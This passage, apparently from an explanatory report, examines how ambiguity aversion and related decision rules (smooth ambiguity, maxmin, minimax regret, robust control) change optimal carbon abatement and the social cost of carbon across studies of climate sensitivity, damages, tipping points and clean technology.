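EU₂ = u₀ − K(a) − d_H + π(a)(d_H − d_L)

The cost is the same in both models, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which is d_H − π(a)(d_H − d_L). Abatement raises π and narrows the difference. With rising marginal costs and diminishing returns to abatement, the condition holds and ambiguity aversion increases abatement. The ambiguity-adjusted weights from the previous section also show how far it can go. If p̂ is the adjusted weight on model 2, the best level of abatement satisfies

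p̂ × π′(a) × (d_H − d_L) = K′(a)

Ambiguity aversion raises p̂ above the government's actual probability for model 2, but never above 1, so even an extremely averse government abates no more than one certain that model 2 is right.

The second example has a continuum of models that do not satisfy the condition. Each model gives a normal distribution for climate damage, measured as lost consumption. The variance σ² is the same in every model but the means differ, and the government's beliefs about the mean are themselves normal, with average D and variance σ₀². A unit of abatement removes a fraction b of the damage and costs k. Utility is exponential with risk aversion r, and φ is a power function with ambiguity aversion ξ. Leaving out constants, the government then maximises

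(bD − k)a − (r/2)(1 − ba)² × [σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²]

The first term is the average net benefit of abatement and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion enlarges only the part of the penalty that comes from differences between models. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a* = 1/b + (bD − k) / (r b² [σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²])

At a = 1/b, abatement removes all the damage and every model gives the same expected utility. If the expected benefit of a unit of abatement, bD, exceeds its cost, the best level is above 1/b and ambiguity aversion lowers it. If the cost is higher than the expected benefit, the best level is below 1/b and ambiguity aversion raises it. For example, when b, r and D equal 1 and each variance is one half, increasing ξ from 0 to 10 lowers abatement from 1.5 to 1.08 if a unit costs 0.5, and raises it from 0.5 to 0.92 if a unit costs 1.5.

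In their working paper, Millner and colleagues give the opposite condition, that aversion raises abatement when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Their objective function is equivalent to the one above, but their printed optimum has the wrong sign on the second term. With a cost of 0.5 and no ambiguity aversion, their formula gives an abatement level of 0.5. This cannot be optimal, because slightly more abatement would raise average consumption and reduce the uncertainty.

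Abatement levels above 1/b are hard to interpret, since they would mean removing more than all of the damage. If 1/b is the maximum in this example, abatement that pays for itself on average is worth buying in full, whatever the government's attitude to ambiguity. If abatement costs more than it returns on average, it works like insurance, and a more ambiguity-averse government buys more of it.

### Paying now for benefits later

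Both examples put costs and benefits in a single period. In practice a government pays for abatement now and benefits later, which makes it harder to establish whether ambiguity aversion calls for more abatement or less. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, report that two earlier teams could not settle this in general, even with two-period models. Lange and Treich (2008) used a simple model of climate policy with a linear build-up of emissions, and Berger and co-authors (2016) used a model of the economy and the climate.

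Jensen and Traeger trace the effect to two terms, which they call pessimism and prudence. The recursive formula from the previous section shows roughly where these come from. Write v_m for model m's expectation of next period's value, and S for the sure value that would be just as good as the uncertain future. The benefit of a little more abatement today is then

β × [Σ p_m φ′(v_m) / φ′(S)] × Σ p̂_m × dv_m/da

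The pessimism is in the last sum, which averages the gains from abatement with the ambiguity-adjusted weights. The prudence is in the square bracket, which scales up or down everything that today's government does for the future. The bracket equals 1 for the exponential φ and is greater than 1 if people become less ambiguity-averse as they become better off, as Baillon and Placido found in their experiment. With a logarithmic φ and two equally likely futures worth 90 and 60, it is about 1.02.

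Prudence in this sense resembles precautionary saving, where people save more because their future income is uncertain. It usually favours investing in a better future, but Jensen and Traeger add that it doesn't always favour abatement, because climate uncertainty translates non-linearly into welfare, which can change the size of the effect and even its sign. If richer people were instead more ambiguity-averse, φ would make the bracket less than 1 and weaken the case for any spending on the future.

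### Ambiguity about what?

The cheap-or-costly example suggests that the answer depends on what the models disagree about. Liu, Wang and Zhang tested this in a climate-economy model with smooth ambiguity preferences. The publisher's summary, KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), gives the best cut in emissions relative to business as usual for each source of ambiguity:

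| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage | 54.11% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% |

Aversion to ambiguity about costs therefore lowers abatement by 2.7 percentage points, about as much as aversion to ambiguity about damage raises it. Sources of ambiguity that push in the same direction reinforce each other, while damage and cost ambiguity partly offset each other. The sizes of these illustrative effects depend on the assumed degree of aversion and on how much ambiguity the modellers assign to each source, so the signs are more informative than the exact figures. The signs also agree with the reasoning above. Liu and his colleagues also find that abatement can fall sharply, or disappear, if the decision-maker believes that others overstate climate change or its damage. This effect comes from the decision-maker's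 beliefs, so a critic who wants less abatement may be just as averse to ambiguity.

For actual climate policy, then, it matters whether experts disagree more about the costs of abatement or about its benefits. Millner and colleagues treat only climate sensitivity as ambiguous in their simulations, and they acknowledge that ambiguity about costs could change their results. They expect ambiguity aversion to still raise the value of abatement as long as the costs are less ambiguous than the benefits.

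Some recent evidence supports that expectation. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines published assumptions about economic growth and emissions, the climate, abatement costs and damages into 100 model structures, finds the best policy for each, and compares those policies by minimax regret. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused on average four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The difference came mainly from the damage functions, especially those in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and from the growth and emissions scenarios. The minimax-regret policy reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that maximises expected welfare with all structures weighted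 equally.

Aversion to regret may not account for all of those thirty years. Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret, and the top-ranked policy again decarbonises fully in 2050. But if regret is measured in welfare, minimising average regret with equal weights is the same as maximising average welfare, because the best attainable welfare under each model is constant. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects how they measure regret or which policies they compare.

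Their result also doesn't settle the question for the smooth rule, because it shows only that too little abatement is very costly under some models. Millner and colleagues' condition also requires welfare to be low under those models. With rapid economic growth, high emissions could make abatement very beneficial even though people are rich. If the models differ mainly in growth, ambiguity aversion could therefore favour less abatement.

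### Opposite advice from the same evidence

The choice of rule can matter as much as the source of ambiguity. *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2017) compared expected utility with maxmin and with unanimity across the priors, taking the status quo as the default. Maxmin violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The unanimity rule satisfies it but doesn't require a person to be able to rank every pair of options.

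Their calculation has two possible states a century from now. In the bad one, warming exceeds 5°C and business as usual leaves consumption 22 percent lower than in the good one. A climate policy would raise consumption by 20 percent in the bad state and reduce it by 2 percent in the good state. Drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they let the probability of the bad state range from 4 to 12 percent and use 7.5 percent for the expected-utility calculation. All three decision-makers share this evidence, the same discount rate and the same attitude to risk.

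If the policy costs no more today than business as usual, it is worth adopting when the probability of the bad state exceeds a threshold of between 6.4 and 8.1 percent, depending on risk aversion. The unanimity rule always rejects the policy, because it fails the test at 4 percent. Maxmin always selects it, because maxmin evaluates both options at their worst, which is at 12 percent, and the policy is better there. Expected utility selects it only for the higher levels of risk aversion. When scientists disagree more, the range of probabilities widens, which makes the policy more attractive under maxmin and less attractive under the unanimity rule.

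The unanimity rule can also call for action if the stakes are high enough or the policy is cheap enough. For one moderate choice of risk aversion and discount rate, it calls for abandoning business as usual once the loss in the bad state reaches 58 percent, or if the policy costs only 1 percent of consumption in the good state. Maxmin calls for action less often when the policy also raises costs today. Of the costlier combinations that Chambers and Melkonyan considered, between 0.02 and 14 percent are acceptable under maxmin, depending on the discount rate and risk aversion.

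Maxmin favours action in this calculation because the status quo is the riskier option and the policy narrows the gap between outcomes in the two states. Chambers and Melkonyan point out that if the status quo had no uncertainty, maxmin could reject policies that expected utility would adopt.

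## What did the rules say about rival estimates of climate sensitivity?

Economists have tested these rules on climate sensitivity mostly with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, and their results seem to conflict. Ambiguity aversion more than doubles the value of a climate policy in one study but adds only about a dollar to the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in another. The two teams gave the government different powers and assumed different harm from extreme warming, and the difference in assumed harm probably explains more of the gap.

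### Twenty distributions and fixed emission paths

Millner and colleagues gave each of the twenty distributions in their chart the same second-order weight, because they had no way of telling which were better. They compared three emission paths from Nordhaus's work rather than looking for the best policy: business as usual, a path meant to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level), and one meant to hold it at 420. For each path they used DICE to calculate how much people would consume over the next two centuries at every climate sensitivity from 1 to 10°C.

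They then averaged utility within each distribution, applied the smooth rule across the distributions, and converted the result into an equally good constant level of consumption. A gain of 1 percent means that following the path instead of business as usual is as good as a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption. Their coefficient of ambiguity aversion, ξ, is 0 for a government that simply averages. They treat 10, a figure calibrated to laboratory choices, as typical of an ambiguity-averse government, and test values up to 50.

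| Path | Damage function | Gain without aversion | Gain with aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | Standard | 0.63% | 0.76% (ξ = 50) |
| 420 ppm | Standard | 0.09% | 0.25% (ξ = 50) |
| 560 ppm | Steep | 20% | about 45% (ξ = 10) |

The figures for standard damages come from the 2010 working paper and assume that the ambiguity never resolves. Those for steep damages come from the journal version, *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2013). In that version, Millner and colleagues drop the 420 ppm path and call the effect under standard damages small, but they don't repeat the percentages.

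With standard damages, aversion would not change the government's choice among the three paths. Even at ξ = 50, the 560 ppm path is about half a percent better than the 420 ppm path, and both are better than business as usual. The steep damage function, which Martin Weitzman proposed, gives the same loss as the standard one at 2.5°C of warming, 1.7 percent of output, but at 5°C it gives a loss of 25 percent rather than 6.5 percent. With his function, moderate aversion more than doubles the value of the 560 ppm path.

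The damage function matters so much because the twenty distributions of climate sensitivity differ mainly in their upper tails. With standard damages, even very high sensitivity reduces income by only a modest share, and the people affected will be much richer than people today, so all twenty distributions give nearly the same expected utility. With steep damages, the differences in the tails produce large differences in consumption. Concave utility magnifies these differences because a given loss reduces utility more when people have less.

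Millner and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the social discount rate, the rate at which a government should discount future consumption:

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and μ is average consumption growth. The variance of growth within a model is σ², and the variance between models is σ₀². Ambiguity aversion enters only through the last term, which lowers the discount rate and so gives future damage more weight. In the runs with standard damages, growth averages 1 to 2 percent a year, and both variances are less than a millionth of that. With η at 2 and ξ at 10, the last term is therefore below a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, while the growth term ημ is 2 to 4 points. With steep damages, the spread between models in the next century is ten to a hundred times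 larger relative to average growth. The formula assumes normally distributed growth, which does not match the simulations exactly, so it explains the pattern better than the amounts.

If η equals 1, the last term in the formula is zero and ambiguity aversion has no effect, however steep the damages are. This happens because the φ used here responds to proportional differences in utility, and with utility proportional to c^(1−η), those differences approach zero as η approaches 1. The effect of an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 10 therefore depends on the utility function used with it, which makes coefficients from different studies hard to compare.

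### A government that can change course

A real government would change its emission path if the planet turned out to be very sensitive, rather than follow a fixed one for two centuries. Jensen and Traeger modeled this with a version of DICE in which the government chooses emissions and investment every year. The government observes the temperature, updates its beliefs about climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule, and plans knowing that it will learn more. Its initial beliefs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3°C and a variance of 3, which puts roughly two thirds of the probability between 1.3 and 4.7°C. Random weather shocks keep it from learning the true value quickly.

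The government in this model is ambiguity-averse about the climate sensitivity and ambiguity-neutral about the weather. Each possible sensitivity counts as a separate model, so all uncertainty about sensitivity is ambiguity. Millner and colleagues counted only the differences between their twenty curves as ambiguity and treated the spread within each curve as risk. On that basis alone, the effect should be larger in Jensen and Traeger's study.

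Jensen and Traeger found that ambiguity aversion has a very small effect on the social cost of carbon. In their July 2022 draft, raising the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 per tonne of carbon to the 2015 figure, or about $1.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of the gas. In their August 2022 slides, the effect on the 2020 figure ranges from less than 1 percent to 8 percent as the coefficient rises to 100. The slides give prices of roughly $80 per tonne of carbon, or about $22 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The latest version, *Pricing an uncertain climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2025), is still work in progress and reaches the same conclusion.

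Jensen and Traeger conclude from this that a government can merge the scientists' estimates into one best-guess distribution and calculate with that. In their view, earlier studies found large ambiguity premiums because those studies held policy fixed or assumed extreme ambiguity aversion. They also note that a 2020 study by Barnett and co-authors, which found a substantial increase in the social cost of carbon, assumed no learning.

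### Testing the explanation

Learning alone does not account for the difference. Millner and colleagues tested both of the extreme assumptions described earlier, that the ambiguity never resolves and that it resolves after a single thirty-year period. With standard damages, the results were almost identical. In the runs where the ambiguity resolves, the government learns the truth in 2035 but cannot respond, because its emission path is fixed. Learning can reduce the losses from high sensitivity only if the government can act on what it learns.

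The small premium therefore depends on future governments responding to what they learn, and Jensen and Traeger state this assumption. They say today's carbon price should be higher if the climate proves very sensitive and later governments will not react. But they doubt that this is a good reason to raise it, since people would be taxed now because better-informed governments will fail to act later. Still, a government deciding how much to emit has to predict what its successors will do, whether or not it approves. If it expects a slow or partial response, its premium should be higher than Jensen and Traeger's figure, though their results do not show by how much.

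Jensen and Traeger also calculate what happens away from the best path. If the government starts from a much higher concentration of carbon dioxide than is optimal and is very unsure about sensitivity, a coefficient of 80 raises the social cost of carbon by almost 150 percent in the most extreme cases. They take this as the reason that studies with fixed scenarios find large premiums. This is only indirect evidence, because the government still behaves optimally from its bad starting point onwards. To isolate the effect of fixed policy, they would have to run the same model with and without a government that can respond.

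Fixed policy alone also does not produce a large premium. Millner and colleagues fixed the emission paths throughout their study, yet found a small effect with standard damages. Jensen and Traeger's $4 figure uses the quadratic damages standard in DICE, so the two studies agree fairly well where their damage assumptions are similar. The large effect appears when fixed policy is combined with Weitzman's damages. Jensen and Traeger also tried cubic damages, which rise faster than quadratic ones, but only at lower levels of aversion. They acknowledge leaving out fat-tailed distributions, which give extreme sensitivities more probability than a normal distribution does and might increase the premium.

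Extreme aversion is a better explanation for the studies that use maxmin or the closely related method of robust control. As aversion grows without limit, the smooth rule's result depends only on the worst model with any weight, however small. A normal distribution gives some weight to every sensitivity, including absurdly high ones. Jensen and Traeger therefore say that infinite aversion would be useless in their model unless they first excluded some worlds, and the answer would then depend mostly on which ones they excluded. This criticism does not apply to Millner and colleagues, who found their large effect with an aversion coefficient of 10.

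Even so, Jensen and Traeger wrote in their 2022 draft that the reason for the small effect was not obvious and needed further investigation. One possible reason follows from their own equations. Let σ_s² be the variance of the government's beliefs about sensitivity, σ_T² the variance of the yearly weather shocks, and χ the effect of one more degree of sensitivity on next year's temperature. A year of observation then reduces the variance of the beliefs by the fraction

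χ²σ_s² / (χ²σ_s² + σ_T²)

The fraction of the variance that a year of data removes is also the share of the uncertainty about next year's temperature that comes from the unknown sensitivity. The rest comes from the weather. The recursive formula averages over the weather before it applies φ, so the government is ambiguity-averse only about the part that comes from sensitivity. If a year of data removes 5 percent of the variance, only about 5 percent of the uncertainty in next year's news counts as ambiguity, and the rest counts as ordinary risk. When learning is slow, most bad news about sensitivity will therefore look like bad weather when it comes, and the government is not especially averse to weather risk.

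If this is right, the premium is small partly because the recursive formula evaluates the future one year at a time, which is needed to produce a plan that later governments will want to carry out. A policymaker who mainly worries about being stuck for centuries with a very sensitive climate could reasonably object that the formula never evaluates that prospect as a whole.

### A model in which emissions do not warm the planet

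The twenty distributions all come from scientists who agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Some politicians and voters reject even that. *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2017) works out how a government should act if it gives them some chance of being right. The paper's mainstream model is the 2013 version of DICE. Its denial model has the same economy, damages and discounting, and differs only in that industrial emissions never enter the atmosphere, so warming peaks at 1.3°C whatever the government does.

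The government first chooses between the carbon price that is best under the mainstream model and no carbon price. The payoffs are welfare gains as percentages of one year's world output, measured from the case where the mainstream model is right and the government does nothing:

| | Price carbon | Do not price carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream model is right | 17% | 0% |
| Denial model is right | 34% | 41% |
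| Lowest payoff | 17% | 0% |
| Largest regret | 7% | 17% |

Pricing carbon gains 17 points if the mainstream model is right and loses 7 if it is wrong. A government that averages over the two models should price carbon unless it gives the denial model a probability above 17/24, or about 70 percent. Maxmin and minimax regret both favour pricing carbon. Alpha-maxmin also favours it if α is above 7/24, or about 0.29, so a government using that rule would do nothing only if it were quite optimistic.

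The 70 percent threshold exists only because the government has two options. If it can set any price, some price is worthwhile as long as it isn't certain that the denial model is right. For a government that averages, van der Ploeg and Rezai calculate these prices for 2020, along with the peak warming that would follow if the mainstream model were right:

| Probability of the denial model | Carbon price per tonne of CO2 | Peak warming |
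|---|---|---|
| 0% | $21.1 | 3.3°C |
| 10% | $19.1 | 3.5°C |
| 30% | $15.0 | 3.8°C |
| 50% | $10.8 | 4.2°C |
| 70% | $6.6 | 4.8°C |
| 90% | $2.2 | 6.3°C |
| 100% | $0 | 7.0°C |

The price falls almost in a straight line as the probability of the denial model rises, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does no harm in that model. With a 10 percent chance of no harm, the expected harm is about 10 percent lower. Van der Ploeg and Rezai also derive prices from a 2009 survey by Doran and Zimmerman. The price is $20.5 if the probability is 3 percent, the share of climate specialists who did not consider human activity a significant cause of warming, and $12.5 if it is 42 percent, the share of the American public. A share of survey answers is a poor substitute for a probability, and the public's opinion is weak evidence about physics. But the calculation does show that a carbon price is still justified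 when there is a great deal of doubt about whether emissions do harm.

Under maxmin, doubt about the mainstream model has no effect on the carbon price. Welfare is lower under the mainstream model than under the denial model whether or not the government prices carbon, so a maxmin government uses only the mainstream model and sets the price at $21.1. If the denial model has a 10 percent chance of being right, switching from averaging to maxmin can therefore raise the price by only $2. This is a numerical case of Millner and colleagues' first example in the previous section, in which even an extremely ambiguity-averse government abates no more than one that is certain emissions do harm.

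Minimax regret leads to a slightly different result once the government can choose any price. The best price under the mainstream model is $21.1, so regret there is zero, and a slightly lower price would barely raise it. Under the denial model, regret at $21.1 is 7 percent, and a lower price would reduce it. The price that minimises the largest regret is therefore below $21.1. Van der Ploeg and Rezai found something similar when they compared five policies across eight combinations of high or low growth, high or low damage, and the two climate models. When they included the denial model, minimax regret selected a policy that would let warming peak at 3.5°C in the mainstream world with high growth and low damage. Without the denial model, it selected one with a peak of 3.3°C.

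The smooth rule gives prices between those of averaging and maxmin. A government that averages sets a price of $15 if it gives the denial model a probability of 30 percent. A government that uses the smooth rule with an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 800 sets the same price at a probability of 66 percent. With that coefficient, a government that considers the two models equally likely acts as if the denial model had a probability of about 20 percent.

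A coefficient of 800 sounds fantastic next to the 10 in Millner and colleagues' study. The explanation is again that the coefficient responds to proportional differences. Total future welfare in this model is worth more than a hundred years of world output, so a difference of 17 percent of one year's output is tiny by comparison. With the best mainstream policy in place, welfare is about 10,520 percent of a year's output under the mainstream model and 10,537 percent under the denial model. With equal probabilities, the ambiguity-adjusted odds of the denial model are

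(10,520 / 10,537)^800 ≈ 0.27

which corresponds to a probability of about 22 percent, close to the published 20. A coefficient of 10 would leave the probability at almost exactly one half. If that is a realistic degree of aversion for this utility scale, the smooth rule and plain averaging recommend practically the same carbon price.

Other assumptions affect the price much more. Van der Ploeg and Rezai also let the government discount the future less than private investors do. It discounts utility at 0.1 percent instead of 1.5 percent and is less averse to inequality between generations. The price under the mainstream model then rises from $21.1 to $91.3. Giving the denial model a 10 percent chance lowers it to $83.7.

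The exercise is also one-sided, because the main comparison considers only the possibility that the mainstream model is too pessimistic. An agnostic government might think it equally possible that DICE underestimates the warming from emissions. If the set included a more severe climate model, averaging could produce a price above $21.1, and the maxmin policy would be based on the severe model instead of the mainstream one.

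### Has the disagreement about sensitivity narrowed?

All these simulations use estimates of climate sensitivity from some years ago. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, observed that the "likely" range had hardly changed from 1.5 to 4.5°C in more than thirty-five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change raised the lower end to 2°C in its 2007 report, but returned it to 1.5°C in 2013 and declined to give a best estimate. Its 2021 report narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

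The width of the range fell from 3 to 1.5 degrees. The panel uses "likely" for a probability of about two thirds. A normal distribution with that probability between 2.5 and 4°C has a variance of about 0.6. Jensen and Traeger's starting beliefs, which they matched to the 2013 range, have a variance of 3. The comparison is rough because the true distribution is probably skewed towards high values, but it suggests that their small premium would be even smaller with the 2021 estimates.

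Researchers may still disagree even though the range is narrower. The range is the panel's summary of the evidence, and Jensen and Traeger point out that estimates from ancient climates, instrument records and the physics of feedbacks still give quite different results. About a third of the probability also remains outside the range. The chance of a sensitivity well above 4°C matters most to the ambiguity premium when damages are steep, and the "likely" range does not show how that chance is distributed or how much the research groups disagree about it.

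Recent economics papers still treat sensitivity as ambiguous. Jensen and Traeger repeat in the 2025 version of their paper that nobody can reliably quantify the likelihood of different warming scenarios. Liu, Wang and Zhang also count sensitivity as a source of ambiguity in a study that KeAi summarised the same year. But in the 2026 comparison by Rennels and colleagues described earlier, the large regrets from abating too little came mainly from the damage functions and the scenarios for growth and emissions. As the central estimates of sensitivity have converged, disagreement about what a given amount of warming would do to the economy has become relatively more important.

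## What did they say about rival damage estimates and tipping points?

Damages are even harder to estimate than climate sensitivity. No industrial economy has experienced 4 or 5°C of warming, so economists extrapolate from small changes, and their estimates depend on the curve they choose.

The two functions that Millner and colleagues compared agree at 2.5°C, but at 5°C the standard function gives a loss of 6.5 percent of output and Weitzman's gives 25 percent. The standard loss rises roughly with the square of warming, so doubling the warming roughly quadruples it. Weitzman's function has an additional term that rises with nearly the seventh power of warming, so doubling the warming multiplies that term by more than 100. The term accounts for most of the loss at 5°C but adds only about a quarter of a percentage point at 2.5°C, too little to detect in economic data.

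Economists also disagree about whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose one economist thinks warming makes output 1 percent lower than it would have been, and another thinks it reduces annual growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. After five years, both predict a loss of about 1 percent. After a century, the first still predicts 1 percent and the second predicts 18 percent. Economists could in principle tell which is right by looking at the years after a hot spell, because output catches up if only its level has fallen. But recessions, wars and policy changes obscure such small differences.

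### Two stylised experts

Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, made an early attempt to apply a rule for ambiguity to this dispute. They started from a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, which implies that a rational choice made without probabilities depends only on the best and worst possible outcomes. According to Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, Woodward and Bishop applied this to DICE with two experts, one who expected moderate damages, as in William Nordhaus's base case, and one who expected the damages of Nordhaus's catastrophic scenario. They argued for maxmin, and therefore for the emission path that is best if the pessimist is right.

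This recommendation follows almost directly from the set-up, because the moderate expert's estimates have no effect under maxmin if the pessimist expects more harm from every emission path. The calculation itself gives no reason to take the catastrophic scenario seriously.

Woodward and Bishop also found that the case for early abatement was stronger if the government would later learn which expert was right. A plausible reason is that a government can relax a policy that proves too strict, but cannot easily undo past emissions.

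### Twelve scientists on the Atlantic circulation

*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) uses estimates from real experts. In interviews published in 2007, Zickfeld and co-authors asked twelve climate scientists how likely different amounts of warming by 2100 were to make the Atlantic overturning circulation collapse. This system of currents carries heat north from the tropics. One scientist did not answer, and three put the chance at zero at every temperature. For warming of 4°C above the 2000 level, three put it at 40 percent or more. For 6°C, two put it at 90 percent.

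The scientists disagree much more about a hot world than about a cool one, and Berger and colleagues show why this matters. Let c_m be expert m's probability of collapse, which falls with abatement a, and let σ² be the variance of these probabilities across the experts. Then

dσ²/da = 2 × Cov(c_m, dc_m/da)

Abatement therefore reduces disagreement if it tends to lower the probability most for the most worried experts. This condition resembles the one from Millner and colleagues described earlier, but it allows the experts' curves to cross. Berger and colleagues conclude that if abatement reduces disagreement, a government with an exponential φ always abates more than one that averages.

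"Always" overstates the result, which holds for two experts or for slight aversion but can fail with three or more experts and stronger aversion. Suppose three experts put the chance of collapse at 0, 50 and 60 percent, and extra abatement would lower these figures by 0, 10 and 4 points. Disagreement shrinks, and the average chance falls by 4.7 points. But a government close to maxmin gives nearly all the weight to the most worried expert, whose estimate falls by 4 points, so it values this abatement less than an averaging government does. The exception does not seem to matter for the Atlantic circulation, since Berger and colleagues report similar results with maxmin.

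To quantify the effect, they gave the experts equal weight and added the collapse to DICE. In the model, the government learns in 2100 whether the circulation has collapsed. If it has, the economy permanently loses a further 20 percent of output. They describe this figure as speculative and take it from the average size of past economic disasters. The government learns nothing about the experts' reliability before 2100.

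In their version of the smooth rule, a government is neutral towards ambiguity if its aversion to model uncertainty, μ, equals its aversion to risk, ρ. When both are 1, the possible collapse raises the 2015 social cost of carbon from $17.7 to $20.8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Raising μ to 10 adds only another 70 cents. Cumulative emissions to 2100 respond a little more, and are 15.3 percent below the standard DICE path for the neutral government and 18.8 percent below it for the averse one.

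The effect grows quickly with the assumed loss. Berger and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 10, with ρ at 4, for three sizes of loss:

| Permanent loss of output after a collapse | Further cut in cumulative emissions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 19.8% |

Tripling the loss makes the effect about fifteen times as large. These figures overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion, though, because a government with a μ of 0 and a ρ of 4 likes ambiguity. If the comparison starts from an ambiguity-neutral government instead, only a little over half of the cut remains with a loss of 20 percent.

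### A threshold at an unknown temperature

A government that watches the climate from year to year can learn something about where a tipping point lies. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) builds this learning into DICE. In the paper's model, crossing an unknown temperature changes the climate permanently. One kind of tipping point raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C, for example because warming releases methane from frozen ground. The other weakens the oceans and forests that absorb carbon dioxide, cutting the rate at which they remove it from the air by 25, 50 or 75 percent.

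The government considers every temperature between the highest one already reached and 4.27°C equally likely to be the threshold. If warming rises from T to T′ in a year, the chance of crossing the threshold in that year is

h = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

When the world passes a temperature without tipping, the government rules it out as the tipping point and spreads that temperature's probability over the remaining ones, so the next rise becomes riskier. A rise of 0.02°C carries a risk of about 0.6 percent at 1°C of warming, but 1.6 percent at 3°C if the world has not tipped by then.

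For a government that is neutral towards ambiguity, the mere possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by up to 45 percent in the main runs. In 2015, that tax is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide without a tipping point, $13.50 with the strongest change in climate sensitivity, and $14 with the strongest weakening of the carbon sinks. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C.

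Ambiguity aversion adds much less. Lemoine and Traeger applied the recursive smooth rule to the chance of tipping and ordinary expected utility to the weather. They raised the aversion coefficient from 2, which is neutral in their model, to 100, which they call extreme. For the middle-strength version of each tipping point, this raised the 2015 tax by 6 percent. It raised the 2050 tax by 12 percent for the change in sensitivity and 7 percent for the weaker carbon sinks. In the abstract of the journal version, *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), they write that aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

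Their equations help to explain this. Let V₀ be the value of the future if the climate does not tip next year and V₁ its value if it does. A neutral government values a small reduction in the chance of tipping in proportion to V₀ − V₁. When the yearly risk is small, ambiguity aversion multiplies that value by approximately

1 + A × (V₀ − V₁) / 2

where A is the government's absolute ambiguity aversion. The multiplier is well above 1 only if aversion is strong and tipping costs a great deal of welfare. In this model a government can limit the cost after a jump in climate sensitivity by cutting emissions sharply. Aversion also gives less weight to the future without tipping, and so to the ordinary damage that emissions do there, which offsets part of the increase.

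If the yearly risk of tipping were large, aversion could even reduce what a government would pay to lower it. Spending on prevention leaves the government with less money if the climate tips anyway, and an averse government minds that more.

Assumptions about the tipping points make a far bigger difference. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review, describes one calculation in which a tipping risk raises the 2005 carbon tax by around 50 percent. In another, where passing one tipping point can make others more likely, the social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold. Nordhaus found that the break-up of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to that cost. *Costly tipping points* gives a central estimate that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, with a 10 percent chance that they more than double it.

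### Damage, technology and large premiums

The large premiums come mainly from robust control, which uses the "multiplier" criterion described earlier. One can picture its minimum over weights as the choice of an adversary who is penalized for shifting the probabilities. *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2020) applied this approach to uncertainty about both the climate and damages. Jensen and Traeger contrasted that paper's substantial premium with their own small one.

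The most recent successor, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026), shows where such a premium comes from. It gives the government 144 climate models and twenty damage curves, with equal starting weights within each set. The government cannot learn which climate model is right, but at some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming it finds out which damage curve is right. It can also fund research, which raises the chance of a breakthrough that ends the need for fossil fuels.

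Some of these damage curves are steep. A simplified version of the model uses a single curve with average steepness, which gives a loss of nearly 20 percent of consumption at 3.5°C. The ordinary damage function in Berger and colleagues' version of DICE gives about 3 percent of output at that temperature.

Barnett and his co-authors then let the adversary distort one source of uncertainty at a time. The table gives the resulting social cost of global warming for two degrees of aversion:

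| What the adversary can distort | Less averse | More averse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Climate models | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Damage curves | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Productivity of capital | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Clean technology | 84.2 | 133.4 |
| All four | 94.6 | 187.3 |

Aversion to uncertainty about everything raises the social cost by 73 percent in one case and 242 percent in the other. Aversion to uncertainty about damages alone raises it by only 4 or 9 percent, even though some of the damage curves are steep. Most of the increase comes from the fear that clean technology will arrive late. A government without this aversion gives the clean-technology breakthrough a 60 percent chance of coming before the news about damages, while the more averse government acts as if that chance were 22 percent.

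Damage uncertainty matters more when the technological breakthrough may come late. For the more averse government, the separate effects of the four sources add up to about 82, but their joint effect is about 133. This is probably because a severe damage curve does less harm if the world will soon stop emitting anyway than if the breakthrough may be many decades away and the world could get much hotter.

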